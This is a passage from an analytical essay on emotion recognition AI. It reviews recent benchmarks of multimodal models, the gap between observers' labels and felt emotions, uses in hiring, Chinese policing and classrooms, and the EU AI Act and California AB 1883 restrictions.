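Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, built a benchmark called MIME from 2,000 video clips, each labelled with one of seven emotions. They removed facial details, the whole face, the picture, the sound, or a combination of these from most of the clips. Guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. The first column below gives the F1 score, which penalises both wrong labels and missed cases, for all clips, and the other two give accuracy.

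| Model | F1, all clips | Accuracy, nothing removed | Accuracy, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.6 | 46.1 | 44.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 45.3 | 51.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6 | 48.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.0 | 44.1 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.5 | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 27.0 | 23.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.2 | 22.8 | 43.5 |

These are not the strongest models available, and several are small, cheap versions. Missing inputs don't fully explain the low scores, since no model got much more than half of the complete clips right. The three GPT models did far better with sound alone than with the complete clips. Each condition used its own subset of clips, so easier clips could account for some of that difference, but the other four models did not improve on the sound-only subset. The GPT models evidently combine the inputs badly, so the extra context did not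 help them.

Tests of stronger models are scarce and cover simpler tasks. Technology analysts at AIMultiple showed 12 recent models 70 labelled photographs of faces, five times each. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the label 67 per cent of the time, Claude Fable 5 63 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent. The sample was too small to show a reliable difference between any two of them, and when AIMultiple repeated the test, nine of the 12 changed rank. Newer versions of some of these models have since come out. On still faces, at least, the general-purpose models of 2026 matched the expected label more often than not.

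The 12 models together recognised anger only 22 per cent of the time. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* describes a similar pattern in models that combine vision and language, which label faces "happy" too readily and often miss fear, disgust and anger. A model that rarely labels faces angry will rarely do so wrongly, so the fault Rhue documented may now be less common in absolute terms. But the gap between groups could persist, as it did for GPT-4o mini on tweets.

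A low score can also reflect caution. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 20 models on about 11,000 face images. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 62 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 23 per cent, largely because it answered "neutral" when the picture was blurry. The benchmark counts those answers as errors, but a job applicant on a poor video connection might prefer them to a confident guess.

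*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2026) looks at whether models use context as people do. Models rated the intensity of speakers' emotions from video with sound. On clips of actors reciting lines such as "Dogs are sitting by the door", Google's Gemini Flash models and Alibaba's Qwen Omni models came close to the reliability of human raters. On speeches from the Canadian House of Commons, where speakers may face away from the camera and colleagues make noise, the models' ratings correlated at best moderately with the human average. Nearly all the models also underrated intensity more for men than for women.

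*ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on recordings of online creators watching videos. Each model was given a creator's reaction and four moments from the video, and had to pick the moment that was on screen at the time. The correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. The best model was right 50.9 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. In a separate check, replacing the reaction with a different one did not detectably reduce GPT-5's performance. GPT-5 may therefore have been relying on how viewers in general would respond to the video, and making little use of the particular creator's reaction.

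A model that relies on the situation can produce a plausible answer, such as grief at a funeral, and be wrong about the mourner who feels relieved. This is the reverse of the failure in Wink/Blink, where the software received a face without its situation. Developers have answered the literal objection that the software receives no context, but Hagerty wanted the context in order to understand a particular person.

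### Agreeing with observers and detecting a feeling

Most of the scores above, like vendors' accuracy figures, measure agreement with labellers. MIME draws many of its clips from existing collections, some made from films and television, so the "correct" emotion is often what annotators thought an actor was portraying. If observers' labels match people's real feelings 60 per cent of the time, and a model agrees with the labels 90 per cent of the time, the model could be right about feelings anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on whether the labels it disagrees with are right or wrong.

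The error can therefore overstate or understate a model's accuracy. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to pick the emotions expressed in 729 of their own posts, and then had strangers and language models guess. On the F1 scale, where a perfect score is 1, the models scored 0.40, still far from matching the users' own answers. People of the same age group, gender and race as the post's author scored 0.32, and people who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. A benchmark that treated the human readers' labels as the truth would have marked some of the models' better answers wrong.

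Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, found much the same with 14 older language models. They took Reddit posts in which the writer had named a feeling ("I feel ...") and hid the emotion word, and the models had trouble supplying it. The task is hard because there are 251 possible words, and some models that missed the exact word did capture the basic emotion.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. An audio model's ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were agreed with outside observers' ratings at 0.48, a respectable score by the usual kind of benchmark, but with the speakers' own ratings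 at only 0.03.

The models agreed more with the speakers on whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, with most scoring around 0.3. Agreement was higher on both measures in a second set of recordings, but those speakers were actors who rated themselves after watching the playback, so they were partly observers of their own performance.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that a language model could estimate how pleasant speakers' feelings were when they talked about something of great personal importance. Its estimates agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8, but agreement fell to about zero when the subject mattered little to them. The same model had decided which monologues were important, with only a light human check, so the 0.8 figure needs confirming. If it holds, software can learn a good deal about the feelings of people who choose to talk about what matters to them, but that would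 not help it judge the feelings of a silent person from camera footage.

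## How the technology is used in hiring, policing and schools, and how law has responded

Companies sold emotion recognition to employers, police forces and schools without good evidence that it could read an individual's feelings. Hagerty and Albert put all three among the uses with "much higher stakes" than testing how customers react to cereal, in the original version of their April 2021 article, published in The Conversation as *AI is increasingly being used to identify emotions*. Sales and pilot projects show that there was demand for the software, but there is much less evidence on whether it hurt anyone.

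### Job interviews

HireVue sells employers software for video interviews, and some of its assessments used to include facial analysis. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* describes algorithms that assigned traits and qualities to applicants' facial expressions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company fed applicants' "intonation", "inflection" and "emotions" into secret algorithms that scored their employability, and many people lost job opportunities as a result.

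In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed the visual component from all new assessments in early 2020. HireVue (2021) said that software for analysing language had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". EPIC (2021) reports that the company also acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". The two reasons are compatible, since a company has little reason to defend a feature that adds little. The first supports Hagerty's case more, because HireVue had good reason to find value in visual analysis but found that it added little to language analysis. But this was the company's own research, and it concerned how well faces predicted suitability for a job, not what applicants felt.

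In the article's opening scene, Hagerty and Albert wrote that systems scoring a candidate's face were "increasingly used". HireVue, one of the best-known vendors, had stopped building them into new products about a year earlier, though it continued to analyse applicants' speech and intonation.

By the time of the announcement, HireVue had hosted more than 18 million video interviews for over 700 customers, though it did not say how many involved facial analysis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 95* lists the harm to applicants as alleged. Proving it would require showing that a face score changed a hiring decision, which an applicant who never sees the score cannot do. HireVue also published an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors looked at only one assessment, for early-career candidates, which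 is too little to establish whether the facial scores the company had already dropped were fair.

### Police interrogation

The main source on China is *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by Vidushi Marda and Shazeda Ahmed for the British free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. They used Chinese-language research papers, company websites and news reports to examine 27 companies, ten of which offered products for public security.

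The company Xinktech wants to build the "AlphaGo of interrogation", a reference to the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. Its Lingshi system tracks 68 points on a suspect's face, along with posture, speech and physiological signals, and assigns the suspect one of eight emotions. Its reported customers include police and prosecutors in Beijing, Xinjiang and five other places. A rival platform from CM Cross converts its readings into a "tension index", with outputs ranging from "normal" to "additional inspection suggested".

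The police have also supplied training data. Officers helped Xinktech label more than 2,000 hours of video. Miaodong, a start-up in Guizhou, said its accuracy rose from a reputed 50 per cent to 80 per cent after a local police bureau shared archived interrogations. Like other vendors' figures, this one may measure only how often the system agrees with whoever labelled the tapes. If the police labelled them, the system would repeat officers' mistakes, such as wrongly judging a suspect evasive, and its verdict would look like independent evidence.

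Much of this information comes from marketing and local news, and companies looking for contracts have reason to exaggerate. One of the few recorded consequences comes from the railway station in Yiwu, Zhejiang province, where, according to a local news story, the authorities used a system from Alpha Hawkeye to catch 153 "criminals" in a year. The offence the story highlighted was carrying two identity cards. Without a count of the passengers the system wrongly flagged, nobody can tell whether it worked or how many people it harmed.

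Better evidence of harm comes from an American programme that used human observers. From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration trained airport officers to look for suspicious behaviour and for expressions from the Facial Action Coding System. Officers admitted to the New York Times that they stopped people, including Black and Hispanic passengers, just because they disliked their appearance, so the theory of suspicious faces had served as a pretext for racial profiling. Chinese vendors nevertheless cite the programme as a success. One article about Alpha Hawkeye claimed, without a source, that the American screening cost $20 a person and the company's own 80 cents. If that is even roughly right, automation would let a police force screen about 25 times as many people for the same money.

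Some of the dangers that ARTICLE 19 describes would grow if the software worked. Certain vendors hint to police that their products can get around suspects' protection against self-incrimination. Software that could accurately read a silent suspect's face would weaken that protection. In a research paper, two researchers at Sichuan Police College proposed an inspection system for the Tibetan border that would identify "Tibetan independence elements" by their expressions. This was only a proposal, but it is the kind of weapon that Raji's second warning describes.

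### Classrooms

In May 2018 Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School presented a classroom monitoring system it had developed with Hikvision, the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras. The cameras scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds. The software classed each face as showing one of the six basic emotions or as "neutral", and also recognised six behaviours, such as reading or laying one's head on the desk. A screen near the teacher showed pupils' grades of A, B or C and the names of the inattentive ones, while monitors in the hallways showed how many pupils were making "sour faces". The school said it had tested the system on only two tenth-grade classes. Later reports differ on whether the school scaled the system back or removed it.

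Unlike in the police cases, some of the people filmed here described the effects. "I haven't dared to be absent-minded in class," one pupil said. Some pupils found that staring straight ahead made the system register them as attentive, and others noticed that attentive classmates had been given a C. A teacher admitted to glancing at the screen but had never criticised a pupil because of it.

These accounts come from a handful of pupils, none of whom supported the system. They are evidence of anxiety and play-acting, but not of lower marks or punishment. They support the milder version of Hagerty's fourth premise, that using a camera to monitor feelings does harm whether or not its readings are accurate. It is less clear that emotion recognition caused the harm. The school said it counted only resting one's head on the desk as negative behaviour, and a camera that detected only slouching might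 have made pupils just as nervous.

Hanwang Education's Class Care System, which at least seven schools had by December 2017, blurs the category of emotion recognition because it classifies behaviour, such as listening, writing or sleeping, rather than emotion. It photographs the whole class once a second. The system rated one pupil as focused for 94 per cent of his English class but low on participation, because he had answered only one question all week. A company technician said Hanwang suggests that schools ask for pupils' consent, but "there's nothing we can do" if they don't. At one school in Inner Mongolia, pupils unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

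Taigusys, which also sells interrogation tools, sorts pupils into types by comparing their expressions and behaviour with their grades. It labels a pupil who listens attentively but gets poor grades the "falsely earnest type", though the mismatch more obviously suggests that looking attentive is a poor measure of learning.

### Uses that nobody announces

Hagerty told the Goethe-Institut that the major users of emotion recognition technology are "not public knowledge", and that companies often build it into other biometric systems such as facial recognition. ARTICLE 19 also had trouble establishing where the technology was in use. Alpha Hawkeye did not make clear whether its pilots at railway stations and airports used emotion recognition or only identified faces. Lenovo sells emotion recognition to schools as an optional module, so it is hard to tell how many use it.

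Estimating harm requires knowing how many people the software has judged and what share of them it hurt, but secrecy hides both. Ten proven cases would suggest a serious problem if the software had judged a thousand people, but a rare one if it had judged ten million. People cannot complain about a score they never knew existed, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the software is safe. But secrecy doesn't show that harm is widespread either, and assuming that every product in a brochure is in use would overstate the harm.

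Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, writes that "a growing number of companies" try to monitor or predict workers' emotional states. Like the earlier evidence, this journalist's report of a trend leaves open how many workers are affected and what happens to them.

### What Hagerty wants done

The April 2021 article calls for public deliberation rather than a ban. In the Goethe-Institut interview that November, Hagerty called for scientific review, "robust human rights assessments" and regulation. She also said governments should ban some uses, "possibly all uses", because no safeguard could make them compatible with human rights.

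Hagerty's argument for a ban rests on human rights, so it would still hold if the technology became more accurate, whereas an argument based on bad science might not. It is also in tension with the call for deliberation, because public approval would not make a use that violates human rights acceptable. Hagerty does not say which uses she would ban first. Her colleague Rubinov was more tentative, suggesting that real-world use should be managed very carefully, "if not paused indefinitely", while the public discusses it.

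ARTICLE 19 wants to ban the design, development, sale and use of the technology. Marda said it had no ethical uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity*. Hagerty's "possibly" allows for exceptions that Marda rules out.

Software that helps autistic people interpret faces is the obvious candidate for an exception to a ban on emotion recognition. An autistic adult who chooses such a tool, knows its limits and can switch it off is in a very different position from a suspect under interrogation. A ban on all uses would take the tool away from that adult because of the harm other products do to other people. This objection to a total ban has limits, since the person whose face the tool reads may not have agreed to it, and an aid that labels every scowl "angry" could mislead its user. Still, these problems are reasons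 to test the tool rather than refuse to discuss it.

Hagerty has given two replies. She warned Tech Monitor that good uses become an excuse for wider adoption, and she told the Goethe-Institut that "we cannot begin to talk about benefits" while the technology is flawed, discriminatory and poorly regulated. The second reply is weaker, because regulators cannot decide which uses to allow without discussing their benefits.

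Cases from China partly support Hagerty's prediction that emotion recognition will spread from aids for disabled people to other uses. Meezao won awards for emotion recognition in shops and banks before it began scanning preschool children. Lenovo first used the technology in customer service and later sold it to schools. Taigusys has put its systems in prisons, schools, shopping centres and care homes, where the Taipei Times (2021) reports that they monitor residents for falls and changes in emotional state. These cases show that companies do carry the technology from one setting to another, but none of them began with an aid for disabled people.

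Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere proposed a different remedy in October 2021. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Lovejoy, McDuff and colleagues, 2021) offers 12 guidelines, because tools once confined to experts have reached people who are often unaware of their limits and may use them in harmful settings. Rosalind Picard, a coauthor and a founder of the emotion recognition company Affectiva, has said that the technology's use "in places like China" worries her so deeply that she is holding back on some of her own work. The two camps agree that the technology can be dangerous but disagree about whether careful developers can make it safe enough.

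Guidelines suit products whose users can refuse them, like the autistic adult's. They help a suspect much less, because the police are the customer and may want the features a careful developer would leave out. HireVue's record can be used to argue either that guidelines work or that they don't. The company published ethical principles and set up an expert advisory board in 2019, while it still sold facial analysis, and dropped the feature within about a year. It attributed the decision to research on what the feature added, not to the principles.

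### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the systems' "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", and partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. Barrett and colleagues applied similar criteria to facial expressions. Hagerty and Albert also combine a scientific argument with a political one, but this does not show that they influenced the Act.

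The ban has an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The exception is narrow under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, so an employer cannot rely on it to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Tiredness does not count as an emotion under the Act, so companies can still use cameras that detect drowsy drivers.

Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes recruitment, and inferring pupils' interest or attention from their faces counts as emotion recognition. The ban would therefore cover much of what the Hangzhou school did. It is less clear whether it would cover HireVue's old product, because the Act bans inferring emotions, and a vendor could argue that the product measures traits. Hagerty and Albert's imaginary interviewer scores candidates for nervousness, empathy and dependability, and only nervousness is clearly an emotion.

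The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover software that infers a worker's mood from the words of an email. This is a large gap, because vendors are moving from analysing faces to analysing language, as HireVue did, and emotion models that analyse text also have racial biases. The ban doesn't protect customers either, so a call centre may track its callers' emotions but not its staff's. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

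The biggest omission from the EU's AI Act is policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards as well, but negotiators left both out of the final text. A separate ban on predicting whether an individual will commit a crime might cover some "early warning" cameras, but it would not clearly stop officers from using emotion recognition on a suspect during questioning.

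The Act classes the emotion recognition it permits as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, a date some news reports still give. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until December 2027, a European police force that uses emotion recognition on suspects faces neither the ban nor the high-risk duties, although data protection law applies.

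The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, which addresses part of Hagerty's complaint about secrecy. But the requirement does not apply where the law permits the system to be used to detect, prevent or investigate crime, so police use is likely to remain the hardest to measure.

### California's AB 1883

California has passed a narrower law, AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law does not specify a start date, but bills signed in one year typically take effect on 1 January of the next (HR Dive, 2026), so it is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027.

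The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state. It also forbids using these tools to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law is broader than the EU's ban in one respect, because its definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications, and so appears to cover software that infers moods from emails.

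In another respect it is narrower, because it protects "employees", defined as people an employer employs, and does not mention job applicants. The job interview that opens Hagerty and Albert's article may therefore remain legal in California. Public bodies count as employers, so the law bars a police department from using the software to read its officers' emotions but does not bar it from using the software on suspects.

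The law does not prohibit surveillance tools that an employer uses "to ensure safety". Read literally, that could allow a company to look for angry workers on the ground that they might become violent. The law also exempts surveillance in some aviation, defence and space work where a federal law or contract makes it reasonably necessary.

Earlier drafts of the bill would also have restricted facial recognition and barred employers from inferring workers' religious beliefs or disability status, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). Employers' groups opposed the bill. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that it severely restrained safety and management tools such as productivity monitoring. That complaint fits the drafts better than the law, which restricts productivity monitoring only if the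 software infers emotions or collects neural data.

Under AB 1883, employers face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The EU's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators removed a provision from AB 1883 that expressly let employees sue, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law does not require employers to disclose their surveillance tools, so those officials will first have to find out who is using emotion recognition.
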